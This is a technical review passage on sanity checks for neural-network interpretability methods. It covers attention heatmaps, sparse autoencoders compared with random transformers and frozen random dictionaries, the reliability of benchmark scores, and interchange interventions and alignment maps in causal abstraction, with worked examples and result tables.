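Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights and left the rest of the trained model intact. Even the trained adversarial models had learned the task. These experiments tested whether changing the explanation changes the output, whereas a randomization test checks whether changing the model changes the explanation. The experiments therefore don't show that an untrained network would produce the same heatmaps.

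Results from image models suggest that attention would pass the randomization test that Guided Backpropagation failed. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute attention between them. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) found that a randomly initialized vision transformer attends equally to every patch, while the attention of a trained one separates the main object from the background. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) applied cascading randomization to its own attention-based maps, and the maps degraded. Attention can pass this test and still be a poor guide to what caused a prediction.

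### Attention maps in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models mostly uses attention maps to suggest hypotheses. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention mechanisms, called heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that researchers need to remove or alter heads to learn which ones drive behaviour. It cites a 2019 study of BERT's 144 heads, which found that most contributed little and that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

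*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) extended the 2019 experiments to small generative language models by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those positions rose by 16–24%, with no effect on the behaviour of two models, a mixed effect on a third and preliminary signs of harm on a fourth. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information stored in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. The increase was small in absolute terms, from an average weight of about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. It was verified only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

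Altering a few heads can also understate their role. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a sentence with "Sally" after an earlier mention of "Aunt Sally" in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The model attends to the earlier "Sally", but they do not consider that a useful explanation because it doesn't show why the model attends there. They broke the attention scores down into interactions between features at the two positions and found features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed these features from the attention computation in 3–10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating the name. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

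In large models too, a position can hold information that does not come from the word there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", which a reader could not tell from the text alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

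Attention can also serve as raw material for a better measure. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, deleted random parts of a model's input and measured how the probability of its response changed. They then learned one coefficient θ per head to predict these effects, so that

influence of a passage = Σ over heads of θ × the head's attention to that passage.

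Averaging the heads was often quite inaccurate, but the learned combination performed about as well as methods that require new deletions for every response. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. These methods use deletions to determine which heads are reliable, so they don't have to assume that attention means influence.

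Medical imaging papers differ in whether they test attention heatmaps for faithfulness. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents heatmaps of tissue slides as qualitative evidence. Pathologists reviewed them, which makes them plausible but does not test whether they are faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits the heatmaps of medical models that combine images and text. It checks whether the heatmaps match marked regions better than shifted or random boxes do, whether they agree with radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the output. Every image-text model it audited failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

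## Sparse autoencoders: random models and random dictionaries

Unlike a probe, which can find only the properties that a researcher labels in advance, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers train it on a network's activations, and it produces thousands of candidate concepts, which they then try to name. In one kind of randomization test, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In the other, they kept the trained language model and held part of the autoencoder at random values.

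### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. One proposed reason is superposition. On this hypothesis, a layer represents more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover these directions by training a second network to rebuild each activation vector x from a few of them:

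c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ.

Each cᵢ is the activity of one latent, and dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction, a vector of the same length as x. The first line is the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The second is the decoder, which determines what an active latent adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for both, while later versions usually train the two separately. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. Training minimizes

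|x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second keeps most latents at zero.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, at a penalty of 7α, or as 5 times the third, at a penalty of 5α. Training therefore favours the third latent. This is right if the network has a concept along (0.6, 0.8), but training would also favour that latent if the network had two separate concepts that tended to occur together in the ratio 3 to 4. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the latents match the network's concepts.

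Newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns an activity threshold for each latent. Dictionaries often have 32 or 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations.

### How researchers score the latents

Tens of thousands of latents are too many for people to read, so researchers have language models describe them. Cunningham and colleagues used the procedure from Bills and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the auto-interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the one described as "instances of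 the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

Later versions take less compute because a judge model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge sees the description and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the words that activated the latent. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives a score of 0.5.

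All these scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active. They don't measure whether the language model uses the latent, or whether the latent's existence depends on anything the model learned.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions in the activation space. The latents scored far higher in the early layers, but their advantage over the alternatives shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The random directions were a fairly easy baseline to beat because only their negative values were set to zero. A direction could therefore be active on a large share of all words, and no short description fits such a pattern well. The comparison also didn't show what the scores would be for an untrained language model.

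### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- Step 0 uses the model's actual starting weights, from before training.
- Re-randomized including embeddings replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
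- Re-randomized excluding embeddings does the same but keeps the trained word vectors and the matrix that turns the final activations into word predictions.

They also built a control in which the activations could carry no information about the text. It kept the trained weights but replaced the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

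For their main experiments, Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders with 64 times as many latents as activations, of which 32 could be active at once. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and judged them by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Bigger models had higher scores in every version except the control. The random versions scored relatively low on the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap narrowed with size, and by 410 million parameters the scores no longer separated trained from random models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text gave similar results.

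The control shows that the scoring procedure detects when there is nothing to describe. It also shows that the random models, like the trained one, have a consistent code for each word. A random BERT provides a probe with the same kind of code. If a random model always represents "vegetables" by the same vector, an autoencoder can assign a latent to that vector, and the description "the word 'vegetables'" will predict the latent's activity almost perfectly. In one random Pythia, a latent of this kind scored 0.96.

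The code survives several layers of random weights because multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse structure. If x is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + …, then

Wx = z₁(Wg₁) + z₂(Wg₂) + …,

which is a sum with the same coefficients and new directions. The ReLU units between the matrices complicate this. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could even make its input easier to rebuild from a few latents, including input that was pure Gaussian noise. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of language or add some of their own.

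Heap and colleagues suggest that the scores rise with model size because larger dictionaries allow more specific latents. This is plausible, since Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The smallest model's dictionary has 64 × 512 = 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, while the largest model's has 64 × 4,096 = 262,144, or about five per token. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because on the one-billion-parameter model, a dictionary only twice the size of the layer, with four active latents, reconstructed the activations much less accurately and still had similar auto-interpretability scores.

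The scores can also be high when the description is wrong. In a random version of the largest model, one latent responded to the letters "thel" in names such as "Ethel" and "Ethelwald". Its description, which scored 0.94, was of a token for an organization or place where people gather, sometimes specifically for children. A latent for "cou", as in "couple" and "découvrir", scored 0.95 with the description "polite expressions of gratitude". Neither description should have helped the judge much, so the judge must have relied partly on something else, perhaps the repetition of the same marked letters across examples.

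### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did distinguish the models. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated each token's share of the total activity. They computed the entropy of these shares, as the Efficient test does for the scores in a saliency map. A latent that responds only to "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1.

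In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to no token in particular, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high auto-interpretability score, meaning that they responded to many different tokens but a single description still fit all of those tokens. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and do not treat it as a direct measure of abstractness.

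### Results in favour of trained models

Before Heap and colleagues, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a random one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early study at Anthropic. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", and others that were active in seemingly arbitrary mixtures of contexts and had no sensible interpretation they could find. Auto-interpretability scores separated the random model from the trained one well. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of words alone does. Their results agree with Heap's finding that small random models score lower than large ones.

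Chess is another exception. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A chess model also has to work out whether there is a knight on f3 from the whole sequence of moves, and a consistent code for each move is not enough. A random model should do badly on any test that requires this kind of computation.

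When the first version of Heap's paper appeared in early 2025, defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that the problem was with the scoring, not the autoencoders. They argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so a random model gets high scores for trivial latents. The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models. In 2026 they changed the paper's original title, which had claimed that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers. But if the reply is right, a high average score is not evidence that the latents reflect anything the model learned. Researchers had often used such scores to show that one dictionary was better than another.

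### Recovering known features

Randomizing the language model doesn't test whether an autoencoder finds the right directions in a trained one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), first tested this on artificial activations made from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at once, so a perfect solution was possible.

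In one version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

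In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The distribution of frequencies helps explain how such a poor dictionary can reconstruct so well. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability p from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·². The most common 8% of features are those with p above about 0.029. Their share of all feature activity is

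(0.063 − 0.029) / 0.063 ≈ 55%.

An autoencoder that finds only these features can account for over half of the activity. It can also approximate much of the rest with unrelated latents, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap a lot.

The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage did not carry over to real language models, where partly random TopK autoencoders were about as competitive as partly random autoencoders of the other designs.

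Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related conflict between reconstruction and reliability in GPT-2. They measured how often a latent that was active on a text was also active on a paraphrase of it. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average rate for rare latents from 65% to 50%, because many of them were barely strong enough to be among the active latents and a change of wording was enough to make them inactive.

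### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used random parts as the null model. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 latents, and built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder trains normally.
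- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely determines what activates each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the encoder trains normally and the decoder directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on four measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Auto-interpretability is the accuracy of a GPT-4o-mini judge in detection. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately a probe can classify texts from that latent alone. RAVEL tests causal editing. To make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, the experimenter replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country and leaves other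 facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder produced the results for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder produced the one for probing. The table gives the full comparison for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents:

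| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent but does much worse on reconstruction and editing. Across three model layers, two designs and three training runs each, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

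The editing results are less informative than their number suggests. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 for the fact it was meant to change and 1 for leaving the others alone, an average of about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, so the baselines match them mainly because none of them can edit much. On Gemma's layer 12, where editing does work, the trained autoencoder is 0.22 above the score for changing nothing, and the frozen decoder is only 0.05 above it.

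Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so good scores are not surprising. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two measures, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the average for the fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. Still, some of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions as specific as those of trained latents, despite their random directions.

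### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but it leaves a direction a lot of room to move. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t any target direction, both of length 1. Let s be the unit vector along the part of t that is perpendicular to r. Now set

d = 0.8r + 0.6s.

The length of d is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine with r is exactly 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the target is

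d·t = 0.8(r·t) + 0.6√(1 − (r·t)²).

Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. The result is therefore very close to 0.6 for almost any target. By comparison, the best match for a given target among 73,728 completely random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09. Every latent of the soft-frozen decoder can get much closer to one of the model's concepts than the best of these random directions.

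Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder almost certainly can't align with real features. They calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given target direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct for reaching the target exactly, but it doesn't rule out a latent having a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target, which is enough to carry a lot of information about it.

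Their experiments with stricter limits show the effect of this freedom. All the decoders in the table start from uniformly random directions, and the second column follows from the formula above.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Reachable cosine with a target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | about 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
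| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Explained variance and causal editing scores rise sharply once the decoder directions can move at all, so both measures respond to what the decoder learns. Editing scores then level off, with differences smaller than the variation between training runs, so they do not distinguish a partly aligned dictionary from a fully trained one. In probing with one latent, however, the completely random decoder scores slightly higher than all three soft-frozen ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with the concept, whatever its decoder direction.

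One defence is that a dictionary may represent concepts by groups of latents, so tests of single latents underestimate it. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, and that even with five latents the trained autoencoders led the best frozen baseline by only 3.0% to 7.9%. In the Gemma comparison above, however, the lead over the frozen decoder grew from 2.9 points with one latent to 5.2 points with five, which gives the defence some support.

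Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not rejecting sparse autoencoders themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each measure.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a dictionary that beats a random one may be less useful than a method that needs no dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that probes on sparse autoencoder latents did worse than logistic regression on the activations when there was little training data, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Latents might have been expected to help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because the concepts would already be separate. Google DeepMind reported a similar result that year on a safety-related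 task and gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering a model's behaviour with latents worked less well than prompting it or adding the average difference between two sets of activations.

These comparisons remove one reason to trust the benchmark scores, which was that a good score would predict usefulness. They don't show that the latents are meaningless. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance discards the other 15%, which a probe on the full activations can still use.

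Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. As one check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. For probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs had to be at least 0.035 to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 that Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract is smaller than this, although they averaged over three training runs. For auto-interpretability the threshold was 0.016, so a difference of 0.03 between a soft-frozen and a fully trained autoencoder is probably real.

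Chanin also found that two of the scores could get worse during training. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the damage is confined to that category. When each test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained autoencoder was better than a trained one.

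To test the measures, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, so the rarer features served as a control that a good measure should not reward. When the task concerned a common feature, scores from probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well an autoencoder matched the true directions. When it concerned a rare feature, the correlation was 0.01. The bias-removal test failed badly. With 500 latents removed, its correlation with true quality was −0.64. Even with the standard 10 removed, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

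Chanin found that the most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. This is consistent with the frozen decoder's high scores, because a measure can rank trained autoencoders in roughly the right order and still give a random dictionary nearly as high a score. The artificial test could not include auto-interpretability or causal editing, which require real text or a real language model, so there is still no comparable check on them.

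### A random dictionary that detects fine-tuning

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find what further training changes inside a model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether this requires a trained dictionary. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software.

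They compared which latents were active together in each model. For 500 passages of text, they encoded the activations at layers 14 and 22, multiplied the activity of each layer-14 latent by that of each layer-22 latent, and averaged the products. The 10,000 strongest pairs formed a graph. The similarity of two graphs is the number of pairs in both divided by the number in either.

Repeated training runs also produce different graphs, so Chen and colleagues compared the effect of fine-tuning with the differences among six models trained by reinforcement learning. They then replaced the trained encoder with 32,768 random directions, keeping about the same number active:

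| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between reinforcement-learning runs | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Similarity of original and fine-tuned model | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Distance from that average, in standard deviations | −15.9 | −16.4 |

Fine-tuning was as clearly detectable with the random dictionary as with the trained one. The random dictionary's graphs varied more overall, but the effect of fine-tuning on them was also larger. With the trained dictionary, fine-tuning replaced about 325 of the 10,000 pairs, compared with about 190 between two reinforcement-learning runs. With the random dictionary, the figures were about 870 and 640. With either dictionary, the effect of reinforcement learning was indistinguishable from ordinary variation between runs.

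This result comes from one random dictionary. Chen and colleagues later found that graphs built on different types of GPU differ slightly, and they did not rebuild the random ones. Still, the result is easy to explain, because fine-tuning moves the activations and a large set of random directions will detect this movement just as well as learned directions do. Detecting a change is therefore not evidence that the latents correspond to the model's concepts.

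Chen and colleagues conclude that the trained dictionary is needed only to name the changes. With it, they found that most of the lost connections led to a single latent for numbers, spaces and markup, and that the latents losing the most weight responded to boilerplate and function words. To test the natural interpretation that fine-tuning taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate, they removed the earlier latents and measured the effect on the later one. The effect was no weaker in the fine-tuned model than in the original, so the latents had become less active together, but their causal connection had not weakened.

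## Causal abstraction and circuits in untrained networks

Correlations in a network's activations don't show what the network uses, whether they come from a probe or from latents that are active together. Researchers therefore began changing the activations and observing the output. Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for a task, pairs each step with a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the step.

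In 2025, researchers using interventions obtained perfect scores on language models with random weights. Interventions had seemed to solve the main problem with probes, because changing something the network doesn't use should leave the output unchanged.

### Interchange interventions

In one task, the input is four symbols in two pairs. The answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) give yes, while (1, 1, 0, 1) gives no. One algorithm checks whether the symbols in the first pair match (E₁) and whether those in the second pair match (E₂), then outputs yes if E₁ and E₂ are the same.

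Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that implements this algorithm. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If the first pair is equal, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, and otherwise one of them is positive. The same is true of h₃ and h₄ for the second pair. The later layers output yes if the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are both zero or both positive.

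An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some activations with the values they have on another input, the source. The researcher makes the matching replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's. For example, the answer for the base (1, 1, 0, 1) is no. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source (1, 0, 0, 0) changes their sum from 0 to 1. The other sum is also 1, so the network now outputs yes. The matching replacement sets E₁ to "different", which agrees with E₂, so the algorithm also outputs yes.

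Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two outputs match. In this network, swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives an IIA of 100%. Swapping only h₁, which tests whether h₁ alone represents E₁, gives 69% (11 of 16 cases) if all inputs are equally likely.

### Alignment maps

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own set of activations. Suppose a layer stored the sums s = h₁ + h₂ and t = h₃ + h₄ in mixed form, as u = s + t and v = s − t. Swapping u or v would change both variables. To change only E₁, a researcher would have to recover s = (u + v)/2 and t = (u − v)/2, swap s, and convert the new s and the original t back into u and v.

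An alignment map does this conversion. It is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of numbers, in which certain entries stand for the algorithm's variables. The usual way to find one is distributed alignment search, which trains the map by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's, then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. The original version allowed only linear maps, such as the one from u and v to s and t, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

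More flexible maps can produce odd results, as another example by Geiger and colleagues shows. The network in this example has two internal values. One, d₁, records whether the first pair is equal. The other, d₂, is the final answer, which the network computes directly from all four symbols. The output copies d₂, so d₁ has no effect on it.

Since the answer is yes exactly when E₁ and E₂ agree, E₂ is true exactly when d₁ and d₂ agree. A map can therefore convert (d₁, d₂) into (E₁, E₂) and back. For the base (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is equal and the answer is no, which the map converts to "equal" and "different". Changing E₁ to "different" and converting back sets d₂ to yes, so the network outputs yes, as the algorithm does. The IIA is perfect even though the network never combines two equality judgements, because the map combines them when it rewrites d₂.

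### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps exist in general. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
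- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that makes the rest of the network produce it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own activation, in the right order, with at least one spare activation in each layer.
- The network already answers every input correctly.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Different inputs produce different activations, so a layer's activation vector identifies the input. The map can recode this vector so that each number in it identifies the whole input by itself. Any one of these numbers is then enough to look up the input and calculate any variable of the algorithm.

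A swap combines numbers from different inputs, and no actual input produces that combination. The inverse of the map can therefore send it to any unused activation vector. The combined numbers determine what the algorithm would output after the same swap, and uncountably many activation vectors make the network produce that output. The inputs and swaps use only countably many vectors, so an unused one is always available. The inverse sends the combination to one of these, which means the map has already computed the algorithm's answer and the rest of the network only has to output it.

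The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is realistic for transformers. Sutter and colleagues proved that it holds with probability one when the weights are random, which is consistent with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues. Ordinary ReLU networks can violate it, but in the small network Sutter and colleagues used for their experiments, no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations.

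Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of the inputs and the network. The theorem doesn't establish whether training could find such a map or whether the map would work on new inputs. It also doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. The evidence about those networks therefore comes from experiments.

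### Alignment maps on random networks

Sutter and colleagues used the same pairs task, with each symbol represented by four numbers. Their trained networks had three layers of 16 units and were more than 99% accurate. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, the linear map rotates or reflects them, and the non-linear map is a neural network designed to be exactly reversible.

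With linear maps on the trained networks, the IIA for E₁ and E₂ fell substantially in the third layer. Researchers would normally take this to mean that the network had combined the two judgements by then. Non-linear maps scored nearly 100% at every layer, so their results gave no such evidence about where the computation happens.

On networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This resembles the success of large probes on untrained encoders, because the random network preserves information about its input and a map trained on over a million swaps can learn to compare the symbols itself.

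Even the non-linear maps failed for one algorithm, which stores the whole first symbol as its only intermediate variable. Its IIA stayed near 50% on trained networks. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why training hadn't found it. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored more than 99% on those examples, but one trained on the full training set scored no more than 55% on its own training data. The network had also placed inputs with the same answer very close together. In the third layer, the closest pairs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different answers. Telling such inputs apart probably took more capacity than the map had.

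The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. When a text introduces Juana and Kristi and continues "Kristi gave it to", the model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task.

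Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before, so anyone comparing models by IIA would have concluded that training had removed the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

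A model that can't do the task can get a perfect score because every test includes a swap, which replaces half of the numbers in the recoded activations. The rest of the model then receives a vector that the map constructed. If that vector leads to the right name, the model passes the test even though it can't choose between the names on its own.

Linear maps did not reach 100% on the random models. In the largest model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve around training step 3,000. Their IIA came close to 100% only at the end of training, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage. But the earlier study that introduced distributed alignment search had found that even linear maps scored above chance on random networks. In Sutter's experiments, the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests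 the map had learned part of the task.

In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training sentences. When they repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map for the random model no longer worked. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. The non-linear map for the random model had probably learned a code for each name, as a probe can do with words, while the one for the trained model could rely on something that different names have in common.

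### Which maps to allow

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. The task involved three pairs of symbols, and the answer was yes if the symbols matched in the middle pair and in at least one outer pair. One algorithm tests whether the middle pair and the first pair both match, does the same for the middle and last pairs, and answers yes if either test succeeds. The other tests whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers yes if both tests succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables.

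| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Middle pair with each outer pair | about 100% | about 75% |
| Middle pair once, then the outer pairs | about 100% | about 65% |

Non-linear maps scored almost 100% for both algorithms on both networks, so only the linear maps could distinguish the algorithms. Even with linear maps, a score can't be interpreted on its own. Half of the swaps were supposed to change the answer, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. Someone who tested only the wrong algorithm and got 75% might have taken that as partial support.

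Geiger and colleagues replied to the theorem without disputing it, and connected it to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because someone can always pair the object's states with the computation's states. David Chalmers and others answered that the pairing must also preserve causal relationships. Sutter's maps do preserve them, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument.

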